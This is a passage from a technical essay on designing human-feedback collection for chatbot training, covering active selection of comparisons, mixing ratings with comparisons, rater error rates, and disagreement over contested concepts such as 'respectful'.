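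Whether this is an improvement depends on the developer's aim. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, and it is most likely to get near-ties wrong. But near-ties take many more answers to settle. If a developer asks about one pair repeatedly, finding the winner takes about 14 answers when the gap is 1 and about 1,500 when it is 0.1. A reward model needs fewer because it shares information between pairs, but it still needs many more for near-ties, and getting the closer pair wrong does little harm.

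Optimal design in general also relies on approximations when the reward model is built on a neural network, because such a model isn't a weighted sum of fixed features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are.

Dueling bandit methods are designed to find the best reply quickly. They are named after the problem of a gambler who must choose which slot machine to play while still learning which one pays best. In the dueling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. One well-known method, double Thompson sampling, draws a reward model at random from those that fit the answers so far and picks the reply that model scores highest. It then picks a second reply the same way, redrawing the model until the two replies differ. Raters therefore stop seeing replies that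 have no realistic chance of being the best. The drawback is that raters mostly compare good replies with each other, and such data can be poor for training.

### Balancing information against ease

In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. In theory, the most efficient question is whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because the answer would halve the range. But nobody can see the difference between those speeds, so the question is useless in practice.

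Expected information gain should rule out this question, because the second term of the formula is high when a person would be undecided. Bıyık and colleagues tested this on people who watched pairs of robot movements, 15 of them in two simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in shuffled order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from their answers to those questions. However, volume removal is a weak baseline because it tends to choose identical options, and the study did not ask people any randomly chosen questions. With simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

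The same work derives a rule for when to stop. The developer converts the money or time each question takes into bits, subtracts that from the question's expected information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. Someone still has to decide how many cents or seconds a bit is worth. Accounting for money and time also changes which question is best. A pair of long replies worth 0.3 bits that takes three minutes to read is a worse choice than a short pair worth 0.15 bits that takes one minute. The same reasoning applies to choosing between formats.

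The formula avoids questions that are too hard for people only if it describes their limits correctly. A reward model may predict that B beats C 90% of the time because of a sentence about winter sales in the fourth paragraph, but a tired rater may never reach it. The problem tends to grow as labelling goes on, because early answers settle the obvious distinctions and the remaining ones are subtle.

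People find robot behaviours harder to compare when they are similar. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants called about 60% of pairs indistinguishable when the two behaviours were very similar, and none when the difference was large. When they did express a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time even for the most similar pairs. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that people often struggled with the maximally informative questions, so the researchers let them skip questions and mixed in more random ones. *CLARIFY* (2025) selects pairs that are easy to tell apart, which made labelling more efficient in its experiments with people. Unlike a skip button, a tie option records that the person found the two behaviours close. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), an "about equal" option also consistently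 reduced the number of wrong answers.

Another approach lets the rater choose the easier question. *Comparing Comparisons*, presented at a 2024 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces the distinguishability query. The rater sees two pairs, says which is easier to compare, and answers only that one. Suppose the pairs are A and D, and B and C. A rater who finds A and D easier to compare and prefers A has given an ordinary comparison and also indicated that the gap between A and D is larger than the gap between B and C. The query therefore yields some information about strength of preference without asking for a number.

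The paper reports promising results on benchmarks in which people or programs judge the movements of simulated agents. With text, the rater would have to read four replies to give one preference, so the method might not reduce the rater's total work. A pair may also be easy to judge because both replies are short, rather than because the gap between them is large. A developer could reduce this problem by choosing pairs of similar length.

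### First results on language models

Three studies from 2024 suggested that selection could save a good share of the labels needed to train chatbots. They used quite different rules.

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) trained a model with direct preference optimization. At each step, they generated pairs of replies to a large batch of prompts, kept the 128 pairs to which the model assigned the largest difference in quality, and had GPT-4 label them. This selection rule is nearly the reverse of uncertainty sampling. The idea is that some of the model's confident predictions will be wrong, and correcting them will change the model a great deal.

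On a task of writing positive film reviews, the trained model beat the original 82% of the time after 256 selected labels and 76% of the time after 256 random ones. Random selection needed 512 labels to reach 84%. By 768 labels the gap had shrunk to two percentage points, with win rates of 90% for selected labels and 88% for random ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, the model beat human-written summaries 60% of the time after 512 selected labels, compared with 56% for random labels. These are averages over nine runs, so they are fairly reliable, but the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and GPT-4 also judged the results.

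Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) had the advantage of real human labels in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They hid the answers in an existing collection of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and revealed only those that a selection rule chose. The rule scores each comparison by adding its expected information gain, calculated from a set of small reward models, to a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well, and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were not in the training data.

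Information gain without the bonus was no better than random selection on the Reddit data, and Gleave and Irving had found the same in 2022. The saving therefore came from combining the two scores. It stayed at about a third when Melo and colleagues switched from a language model with 7 billion parameters to ones with 70 and 140 billion. However, they measured only how well the reward model predicted choices and didn't train a chatbot on the result.

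Dwaracherla and colleagues compared several rules on the same task. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 replies, a rule picked two, and a rater simulated by a larger model chose between them. Double Thompson sampling reached a high level of performance with far fewer questions than random pairs did, and it also beat infomax. The best rule that used a single reward model without measuring its uncertainty also did much worse than double Thompson sampling. The simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the experiment leaves out the lapses and confusions that make informative questions hard for people.

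### Large gaps, small gains and random choice in 2026

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, makes the most ambitious claim so far. It reports that a model with 9 billion parameters trained on fewer than 20,000 labels matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. The paper also projects that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond its data. The raters were again simulated.

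Selection also accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The conventional method collected all its comparisons on replies from the original, untrained model. The new method updated the chatbot after every 64 prompts, so raters always judged replies from the current version. It also included an adjustment that stopped performance from collapsing late in training. A developer could adopt frequent updates and still choose pairs at random.

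*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) held more of the set-up constant. Thirty language models replied to each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the replies, and a language-model judge labelled them. The study then used the data set from each rule both to fine-tune a chatbot with direct preference optimization and to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on standard benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

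| Selection rule | Improvement of the fine-tuned chatbot | Improvement of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best reply against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model's reply against small model's, unlabelled | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, infomax matched random selection for the reward model, but both infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection for the chatbot. The rules that selected for large gaps did much better. With them, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better chatbot than 60,000 randomly chosen ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match the full randomly chosen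 set.

These results appear to contradict the theory, because a pair with an obvious winner carries little information about what raters prefer. The last row of the table suggests an explanation. Melikidze and colleagues did not have those pairs labelled, but assumed that a reply from a model with 32 billion parameters was better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. This produced the best chatbot and by far the worst reward model. A clear contrast between a good reply and a bad one seems to be an effective training example for direct preference optimization even when the developer learns nothing new about people from it. The gains in the chatbot column are therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants to learn what raters mean by "respectful".

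A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. The rule gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random choice. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, random choice achieved higher win rates, but the rule did less damage to the models' general abilities.

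The clearest benefit of selecting pairs was protection against collapse during training. When Oh and colleagues trained the model Gemma-2B on harmlessness, some of the runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. Stronger models rarely collapsed, so they needed this protection less.

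Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern chatbot's own replies are already good training material, so a selection rule can improve little. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The source of the replies may explain much of the difference from Melikidze and colleagues' results. Their thirty models of very different sizes will produce some excellent replies and some terrible ones, while two replies from the same chatbot are usually similar in quality, which leaves a selection rule few large gaps to find.

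Each cycle of selection also took about 20 times as long to compute as random choice. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify. Whether it is justified depends on the price of a label, since the extra computing time may cost very little compared with paying a physician to read two long replies. Random choice is the sensible default when labels are cheap and the replies come from one capable chatbot. When the labels come from expensive experts, the developer can choose half of the first few hundred questions at random and half by selection, then continue with selection only if it does better on a separate random test set.

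### Batches, near-duplicates and outliers

The formulas above choose one question at a time, but a team of raters needs hundreds at once. If the developer takes the 100 highest-scoring pairs, they may all concern loan-funded shops with optimistic forecasts. The first few answers would make the rest redundant, but the developer can't act on those answers until the batch is finished.

Near-duplicates explain much of the failure Melo and colleagues observed. When they ranked pairs by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. Their bonus for unfamiliar prompts fixed this because the program recalculated it after adding each pair to the batch, which it could do without waiting for answers. Almost every batch then contained only distinct prompts. Optimal design also suits batches because it scores a set of questions as a whole. *Efficient Preference-Based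 Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses it to choose groups of comparisons that people can answer in parallel. A developer without such tools can still cap the number of questions per prompt and remove nearly identical replies.

Preferring unfamiliar items creates the opposite risk. The most unusual prompt in the pool may be garbled text, which the reward models disagree on and which is unlike anything the raters have seen. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could favour such text, and compare this to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty keeps watching static. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists density-aware methods among the standard approaches to active learning. These give more weight to items with many similar neighbours in the pool, so that each answer is useful for more than one item. The weighting shouldn't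 be too strong if the developer is looking for rare but serious failures, because those are outliers too. Reading the top 20 questions before sending out a batch also helps.

### Reusing the answers for evaluation

Outputs selected for feedback differ from the outputs that users see, so the feedback does not represent typical use. Muldrew and colleagues found that the pairs their rule picked included many on which the model was confidently wrong, a concentration that random pairs did not have. Measuring the model's accuracy on the selected pairs would therefore underestimate it. Using those pairs to compare two reward models would also be unfair, because they include unusually many cases that one of the models found difficult. Raters will also appear to agree less if the rule favours close calls.

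Suppose the developer wants to know how often the chatbot praises a plan without mentioning a serious flaw. An automatic filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 replies as suspicious. Raters answer the membership query for 400 randomly chosen flagged replies and 100 randomly chosen unflagged ones. They find 160 violations in the first group and two in the second. The raw rate is 162 out of 500, or 32%, but each flagged reply in the sample represents 2.5 replies and each unflagged one represents 90. The estimated total is therefore 160 × 2.5 + 2 × 90 = 580 violations, or 5.8% of the 10,000 replies.

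The correction works only if every output had some chance of being selected and the developer recorded that chance. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring outputs gives the others no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. Even when the chances are known, large weights allow a single output to change the estimate noticeably. One more violation among the 100 unflagged replies would have raised the estimated rate from 5.8% to 6.7%.

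A simpler option is to set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for outputs chosen at random from real use. The developer should draw this sample before any other selection begins and keep it out of training. If the chatbot changes, raters need to judge a new sample of its replies, since the old judgments apply to a system that users no longer see.

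## Combining formats within one budget

In most research on active learning, the format is fixed in advance and only the outputs are chosen. A developer who can ask for comparisons, ratings and yes-or-no verdicts must also choose the format of each question. The formats differ in accuracy, speed and the information they provide, so the developer needs a common measure of an answer's value.

### Information per minute

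We can compare queries in different formats by dividing each one's expected information gain by the time it takes to answer. Suppose raters pick the wrong reply in 10% of comparisons and give the wrong verdict in 20% of membership queries, and the two possible answers to each query are equally likely beforehand. The gain is then 1 − H(error rate), where H is binary entropy, or 0.53 bits for the comparison and 0.28 bits for the verdict. The comparison therefore yields more information per second until it takes 1.9 times as long as the verdict, which is 76 seconds if a verdict takes 40.

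The repeated questions in a pilot can be used to estimate the error rates. If errors are random, a rater who gives the same answer to 82% of repeated questions has an error rate of 10%, and one who does so for 68% has an error rate of 20%. Repeats don't catch a mistake that the rater makes every time, so the true error rates may be higher.

The even odds matter as much as the error rates. If the developer is already 90% sure which reply is better, the same comparison yields only 0.21 bits, less than a verdict on a single reply yields when both outcomes are equally likely. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and equally common in both directions.

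A bigger difficulty is that the 0.53 bits are about which of two replies is better, while the 0.28 bits are about whether one reply passes. Suppose the developer only wants to know which replies pass, and each of two replies has an even chance of passing. If both pass or both fail, the winner of a comparison gives no information about that. If only one passes, it wins the comparison 90% of the time. On average the comparison gives 0.27 bits about which replies pass, slightly less than a single verdict, and it usually takes longer. The developer should therefore count only the bits that are relevant to the decision.

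If a panel has already placed one reply right at the threshold for being respectful, asking whether reply B is more respectful than that reply amounts to a membership query about B. This question may keep the lower error rate of a comparison.

### Ratings first, comparisons later

Goldberger and Rudi study how to mix thumbs ratings and comparisons to find the best few items in a large pool. At the start, a randomly chosen comparison may pair two of the worst items, which does little to identify the best ones. A few thumbs ratings per item give a rough estimate of quality sooner. Comparisons are better for distinguishing between good items, once the developer knows which items are in contention.

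Their method doesn't impose this order. At each step it estimates every item's quality, identifies the k items that currently lead, and sets a cut-off that, on average, k items would exceed. It then adds up the expected mistakes, which are the amounts by which each leading item's true quality may fall below the cut-off and each other item's may exceed it. Finally, it chooses the question that should reduce this total most per unit of cost.

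Suppose a reply outside the leading group has an estimated quality 0.5 below the cut-off, with a standard deviation of 1. Its expected excess over the cut-off is 0.20. For a reply 3 below the cut-off, it is only 0.0004, so asking about that reply is nearly pointless. A thumbs rating that lowered the first reply's standard deviation to 0.8 would reduce its expected excess by 0.07. A comparison of two replies like the first that lowered both standard deviations to 0.7 would reduce their combined expected excess by 0.20. The two formats are therefore about equally good value if a comparison uses as much of the budget as three ratings, and the comparison is better if it uses only as much as two.

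Goldberger and Rudi warn against a mistake they made themselves, which was to choose formats by how much certainty they add to each item's estimate. This rule favours thumbs ratings, because a rating gives some information about the average quality of the whole pool and a comparison doesn't. Learning the average makes every estimate more certain, but moving all the items up or down together doesn't change which are best. The final version of the method measures each item against a cut-off that moves with the items, so a common shift cancels out. A developer who is deciding what to release should not copy this correction, because they also need the answers to establish the average level.

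Goldberger and Rudi wait until near the end of the budget to start choosing the question expected to improve the current selection most. In an example with 40 items, they did so for the last 5% of the budget. This rule is simpler, but it often cannot rank the questions, because a single yes-or-no answer is rarely enough to change which items lead, and every question then scores zero.

They tested the method on simulated raters who were right in 75% of thumbs-up/down ratings and 85% of comparisons. The pools had 10 to 160 items, and the budget was enough for four ratings per item. They measured how far the total quality of the chosen items fell short of the best possible total. With ratings alone, this shortfall was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with the mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison used as much of the budget as two ratings. When a comparison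 used as much as three ratings, the shortfall grew by 57–167% for comparisons alone but by 43–88% for the mixture, which could use ratings instead.

A simpler plan used the first half of the budget for ratings and the second half for comparisons, but still chose items adaptively. The full method beat it in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29%, and its two losses were within the margin of error. The simpler plan is a reasonable fallback for a developer without the software to evaluate every possible question.

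The shortfall also depends on how often the estimates are updated. In the three cases tested, sending questions in 32 batches instead of one at a time increased it by 5–8%, and sending them in four batches increased it by 31–145%.

### Putting both kinds of answer on one scale

When a budget is split across query formats, analysing each format separately would waste some of the data. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with a threshold, as Goldberger and Rudi do, and estimates that threshold along with the items' qualities.

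Joint estimation lets each format supply information the other lacks. Suppose comparisons have shown that replies A to D are each one unit apart, but not whether any of them is acceptable. If 62% of raters then say that B is respectful, the threshold under the model is half a unit below B. If the model is right, the developer can now predict the "yes" rates for A, C and D without asking about them.

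Fageot and colleagues prove that raising an item's rating never lowers their estimate of its quality relative to the threshold. They also prove that if the answers have a bounded range, changing one answer can move their estimates only by a limited amount.

Fageot and colleagues' simulations, with 100 items, show that mixing isn't always worthwhile. When both formats cost the same, the program chose questions at random and all items counted equally, every mixture did about as well as either format alone, with a slight edge for comparisons. Mixing did better when they made comparisons more expensive, gave the best items much more weight, used the ratings to decide which items to compare, and drew the items' qualities from a distribution in which a few are far better than the rest.

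This last choice makes ratings alone look weak. If two replies have qualities of 5 and 8 and the threshold is 0.5, they get a "yes" 98.9% and 99.9% of the time, so the ratings hardly distinguish them. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 95% of the time.

In the most favourable simulation, a comparison cost as much as eight ratings and the program knew that the items belonged to five groups. Either format alone reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the items' true qualities, while any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget reached about 0.9. But the budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than a developer would collect, so the size of this gain is a poor guide to practice. The finding that the exact split hardly mattered is more encouraging.

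Researchers have also combined formats in real data. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) merges viewers' ratings and comparisons of compressed videos on a Bradley–Terry scale. The ratings covered only part of the collection, but the merged scores correlated highly with the ranking scores across the whole collection. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) applies a joint model to grant reviews in which the same judges gave both scores and rankings.

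In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend the idea to many other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off. They treat each as a choice from a set of options and assume that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with how good it is. A program can then use the same rule to update its estimates after any kind of feedback. In their model, a person who rewards a robot has chosen what it did over what they expected it to do. This shows a weakness of merging thumbs data, since the developer never sees what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the unseen options can make the estimates worse.

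All these models assume that the formats measure the same quality. If comparisons and ratings disagree in a pilot by more than noise can explain, a merged score will mix two different judgements, so the developer should keep the two sets of results separate.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

In a mixed budget, the developer's estimate of the error rate affects both which format they buy and how much weight they give each answer. Suppose they assume that verdicts are wrong 10% of the time when the real figure is 20%. Verdicts will seem as informative as comparisons, so the developer will spend too much of the budget on them. After two "yes" verdicts on a reply that started with even odds of passing, the developer will also be 98.8% sure that it passes, when 94% would be right.

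Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots that learn what a person wants, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They measure the person's accuracy with a rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the difference in quality between two options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person makes fewer mistakes. When the program's assumed β was too high, it became overconfident and treated mistakes as real preferences. Assuming too low a β did much less harm, and the researchers advise erring on that side.

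The true β also changed which format was most informative. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, in which the person performs the task, when β was low, and less informative when it was high. This held even when the person was equally rational in both formats. A fixed order, such as demonstrations first and comparisons later, can therefore be wrong for some raters.

Goldberger and Rudi's results don't support the advice to err low. When their method overestimated the simulated raters' accuracy by ten percentage points, the selection was no worse. When it underestimated accuracy, using 75% for ratings and 85% for comparisons instead of the true 85% and 90%, the shortfall rose by 41% with 80 items and 74% with 160. Good items received more thumbs-ups than the assumed accuracy implied, so the method classified them as excellent too early and began comparing them before it had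 collected enough ratings of the others. The two studies had different aims and methods, so neither gives a general rule about which error is safer.

Measuring the error rate is better than guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal, asked them to give feedback as if it were their own, and fitted β to the answers. They used four goals with five queries each. A developer could ask raters to judge replies only on whether they mention winter sales. Raters will probably make fewer mistakes on this simple criterion than on respectfulness, so the measured rate is best treated as a lower limit on the error rate for respectfulness.

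### Learning a rule from verdicts and preferences

Sometimes the developer wants a rule for classifying new outputs. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) shows how comparisons can help find one. Its program keeps a set of candidate rules and discards those that the answers contradict. (This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who tested comparisons and scores on Mechanical Turk.)

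A comparison can rule out a definition of a concept only if raters never prefer an output outside the concept to one inside it. For example, if a rater finds B more respectful than C, the program can discard every definition of "respectful" that includes C but excludes B. Raters must compare outputs on the concept itself, because a rater might prefer reply D to reply C overall, since D is right about the forecast, while accepting that only C is respectful.

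The total cost is a × (number of membership queries) + b × (number of comparisons), where a and b are the prices per query. In each round, the program finds one promising query of each type and estimates what share of the candidate rules would remain after each possible answer. Each query's loss is its relative price times that share, and the program is more likely to choose a query with a lower loss.

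Two rules then each recommend a format. The first assumes the person will give the least helpful answer, but doesn't count being unable to compare the two outputs as a possible answer. The second uses the average loss from past queries in each format, so it becomes less likely to recommend comparisons if the person repeatedly fails to answer them. A bandit algorithm learns from the results how much weight to give each rule.

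The loss can rank queries badly when their prices differ greatly. Suppose a membership query costs 4 and would eliminate half the candidates, while a comparison costs 1 and would eliminate none. Their losses are 0.5 and 0.25, so the comparison ranks higher even though it is useless. Dividing the expected information by the price would avoid this.

Shah and colleagues ran experiments in which a program answered the queries. In one, a robot had to learn that after crossing water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. As membership queries became more burdensome, the learner used fewer of them and replaced each one with about two extra comparisons. In a second task, about the distance and travel time that a car passenger finds comfortable, it replaced each one with about 2.4.

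This trade is worthwhile only if a membership query costs more than two or three comparisons, and sometimes not even then. Shah and colleagues also tested both methods on seven standard rules about strings of symbols. The table shows the total cost, based on their average query counts, when a membership query costs 8 and a comparison costs 1. It leaves out equivalence queries because both methods used the same number.

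| Rule | Membership queries when used alone | Membership queries in the mixture | Comparisons in the mixture | Cost of membership queries alone | Cost of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
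| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

The mixture more than halved the budget needed for rule 5 but increased it for rules 4 and 7, where the learner asked for about 80 comparisons. The flaw in the loss may be partly responsible. A membership query is unlikely to take a person eight times as long as a comparison, though it might cost eight times as much if the verdict requires an expert and the comparison doesn't.

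Having both kinds of answer also helps check the data. If a rater passes C, fails B and yet finds B more respectful than C, at least one of the three answers is wrong or the wording has misled the rater. The program can detect such conflicts and ask the rater to correct them.

### When comparisons sharply reduce the number of labels

In theory, comparisons can save far more than this. Suppose each reply has a known score for courtesy and another for candour, and a reply is respectful if some weighted sum of the two is high enough. On a chart of the two scores, the respectful replies fill a half-plane, but the developer doesn't know where its boundary line is. As mentioned earlier, membership queries alone may require a verdict on nearly every reply in this case.

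Kane and colleagues add comparisons that ask which of two replies is closer to the line. Their algorithm takes 30 random replies, gets a verdict on each, and uses up to 30 comparisons to find Q, the respectful reply closest to the line. Moving on the chart from Q towards any other respectful reply in the sample leads away from the line, and so does any combination of these moves. Every reply in the wedge that these directions form must therefore be respectful, so nobody needs to judge it. The same reasoning applies on the other side of the line.

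Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining replies, so the expected number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. With 60 questions a round, the expected total is at most about 2,400 for a million replies. For 1,000 replies the bound is about 1,200, more than one question per reply. The actual total may be much lower, but the guarantee is useful only for very large pools.

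The gain can also disappear when the concept depends on three or more qualities. Kane and colleagues construct sets of replies for which comparisons give the same order whichever single reply is the exception, so the learner still has to check nearly all of them. The gain returns if the scores have only a few digits, or if no reply is too close to the boundary and the number of qualities is small. A wide gap around the boundary isn't enough when there are as many qualities as replies. This is a serious limit for chatbot data, because language models typically represent a text by thousands of numbers.

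Like binary search, the algorithm also relies on correct answers to close calls, and one mistake can mislabel a whole wedge.

### Grading two replies side by side

Reading usually takes longer than answering. Fageot and colleagues point out that once someone has studied a long text or video, rating it takes little extra effort. A developer can therefore show someone two replies together and ask them to judge each one as well as compare them.

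Suppose a reply takes 25 seconds to read and each answer takes 5 seconds. Two separate verdicts take 60 seconds and, with the error rates used above, give 0.56 bits about which replies pass. The combined form takes 65 seconds and gives up to about 0.8 bits, along with information about which reply is better.

The real gain will be smaller, because the three answers aren't independent. A rater who has just called B more respectful than C is unlikely to fail B and pass C, even if they would have done so on two separate forms. Reply B will also seem kinder next to D than next to A, so its verdict may depend on which reply it is shown with. Side-by-side grading suits the early stages, when the developer needs a rough idea of how the replies rank and how good they are. For a final decision on release, raters should see each reply alone.

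### A plan for 200 replies

Suppose the chatbot has written 200 replies to the bicycle-shop owner, and the developer wants the ten most respectful ones as training examples. All ten must also be acceptable. The budget is 800 units, or four per reply, as in Goldberger and Rudi's simulations. At 20 seconds a unit, this is about four and a half hours of rating. A verdict uses 1 unit and is wrong 20% of the time, and a comparison uses 3 units and is wrong 10% of the time.

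| Stage | Questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | Two raters judge each of the 200 replies | 400 |
| Early comparisons | 48 comparisons among the replies with two "yes" verdicts | 144 |
| Late comparisons | 52 comparisons among the leading 24 | 156 |
| Final check | Three new raters judge each of the leading 15, one reply at a time | 45 |
| Repeats | Raters answer 25 of the verdicts and 10 of the comparisons again | 55 |

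Verdicts come first because they initially give more information per unit of budget. If a third of the replies are acceptable, a first verdict gives 0.25 bits per unit and a comparison at even odds gives 0.18. After two verdicts on each reply, we expect 48 replies to have two "yes" answers, and 89% of those to be acceptable. Another verdict on one of these would give only 0.11 bits, so comparisons now give more information for the same budget. They also provide the ranking information the developer needs.

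The software should fit a joint model to all the answers so far and use it to choose the late comparisons, concentrating on replies near tenth place. To pass the final check, a reply needs at least two "yes" verdicts out of three. If the errors are independent, about 12 of the 15 replies will pass, and each of those will have a 98.6% chance of being acceptable. The repeats are too few to measure the error rates precisely, but they can show whether a rater has become much less consistent since the pilot.

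The first stage will lose some good replies. Under the model used earlier, a reply whose quality is 3 units above the threshold gets a "yes" 95% of the time, so it has about a 9% chance of getting at least one "no" in two verdicts. If keeping such replies is important, the developer can collect a third verdict for the roughly 64 replies with split verdicts and make about 21 fewer comparisons. Smaller batches would also help because the software could redirect questions sooner.

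The plan would change if the 200 replies answered different prompts, because comparisons within each prompt wouldn't put all the replies on one scale. It would change even more if the developer only needed to know which replies are fit to send. The developer should then use the whole budget for verdicts, starting with three for each reply. About 96 replies would get a split result, and two more verdicts on each of those would bring the total to 792 units. The majority answer would be right for 94% of replies, the same accuracy as five verdicts on every reply, which would use 1,000 units.

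## Finding out whether the concept is contested

The plan for 200 replies treated 20% of verdicts as wrong, which assumes that every reply has a correct verdict that raters sometimes miss. But suppose half the raters call reply C respectful because it is kind to the bicycle-shop owner, and the other half say it isn't because respecting people includes telling them that their plan has a serious flaw. Rating more carefully wouldn't change either group's answer, and collecting more verdicts would only measure the split more precisely. The developer needs to find out what causes a disagreement before deciding what to do about it.

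### Five reasons why raters disagree

Disagreement can come from slips, unclear instructions, missing context, differing tastes, or a dispute over what the concept means. The table gives an example of each for reply C.

| Source | Example | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater skims the reply and presses the wrong button | Ask the same rater again | The answer changes |
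| Unclear instructions | Some raters judge only the wording, while others also judge what the reply leaves out | Clarify the rule and ask again | Raters converge and accept the rule |
| Missing context | Some raters don't know that the user asked for frank comments | Add the context | Raters converge |
| Differing tastes | Some raters enjoy effusive praise and others find it tiresome | Look for stable groups | The same people side together on many replies but don't think the others are wrong |
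| Dispute over meaning | Some raters think respect requires candour and others think it requires kindness | Ask for reasons | Each group says the other misunderstands respect |

People often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, some preferred opposite replies on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each reply, the scores implied opposite preferences on 24%. These figures leave out pairs where every preference was slight. The public version of HelpSteer2 omitted the examples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to get the individual answers from its developers.

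They then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. About a fifth of each sample involved a prompt with more than one reasonable reading. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply described the server and the other started acting as one. Errors in the replies were a cause in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively.

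Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the replies. If two people disagree about a long reply and a short one, length could plausibly be the reason, but one of them may have made a mistake. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). If their classification is roughly right, taste and missing context explain much more of the disagreement in everyday chatbot data than disputes over meaning do. Such disputes are more likely in cases like a MultiPref question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one reply answered the question and the other rejected it.

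### What makes a concept contested

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some disputes about the proper use of a word continue indefinitely even among reasonable, well-informed people. He called the concepts in these disputes "essentially contested". His examples included art, democracy and social justice.

On Gallie's account, such a concept is evaluative, so applying it credits something with an achievement. The achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change how they apply the concept. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie added that all sides must accept the authority of some original exemplar, and their rivalry must help preserve or develop what was good about it.

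"Respectful" meets several of these conditions. It is a term of praise, and it covers both courtesy and candour, which people rank differently. But raters who work alone may not know that others use the word differently, so their answers can reflect different uses before the raters have had any real argument about what it means.

One main criticism is that Gallie doesn't adequately explain why the two sides are arguing about the same concept. If they apply a word by different standards, they may have two concepts that share a name and be talking past each other. Gallie meant the exemplar to rule this out. Critics reply that for many concepts nobody can name an exemplar that every side accepts, and that people who do accept one may still admire it for different reasons.

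The criticism suggests checking whether the two groups of raters agree on any clear cases. If both call reply A respectful and reply D disrespectful, they agree enough for their dispute about B and C to be about one concept. If they share no clear cases, the form is probably using one word for two concepts, and the developer can ask about each separately.

### What each format hides

Suppose two equal groups of raters make no mistakes, and both rank four replies A, B, C, D from most to least respectful. One group considers A, B and C respectful, and the other considers only A respectful. Every comparison is then unanimous, so a developer who collects only comparisons will see no disagreement. A membership query, which asks whether a given reply is respectful, would split the raters evenly on B or C.

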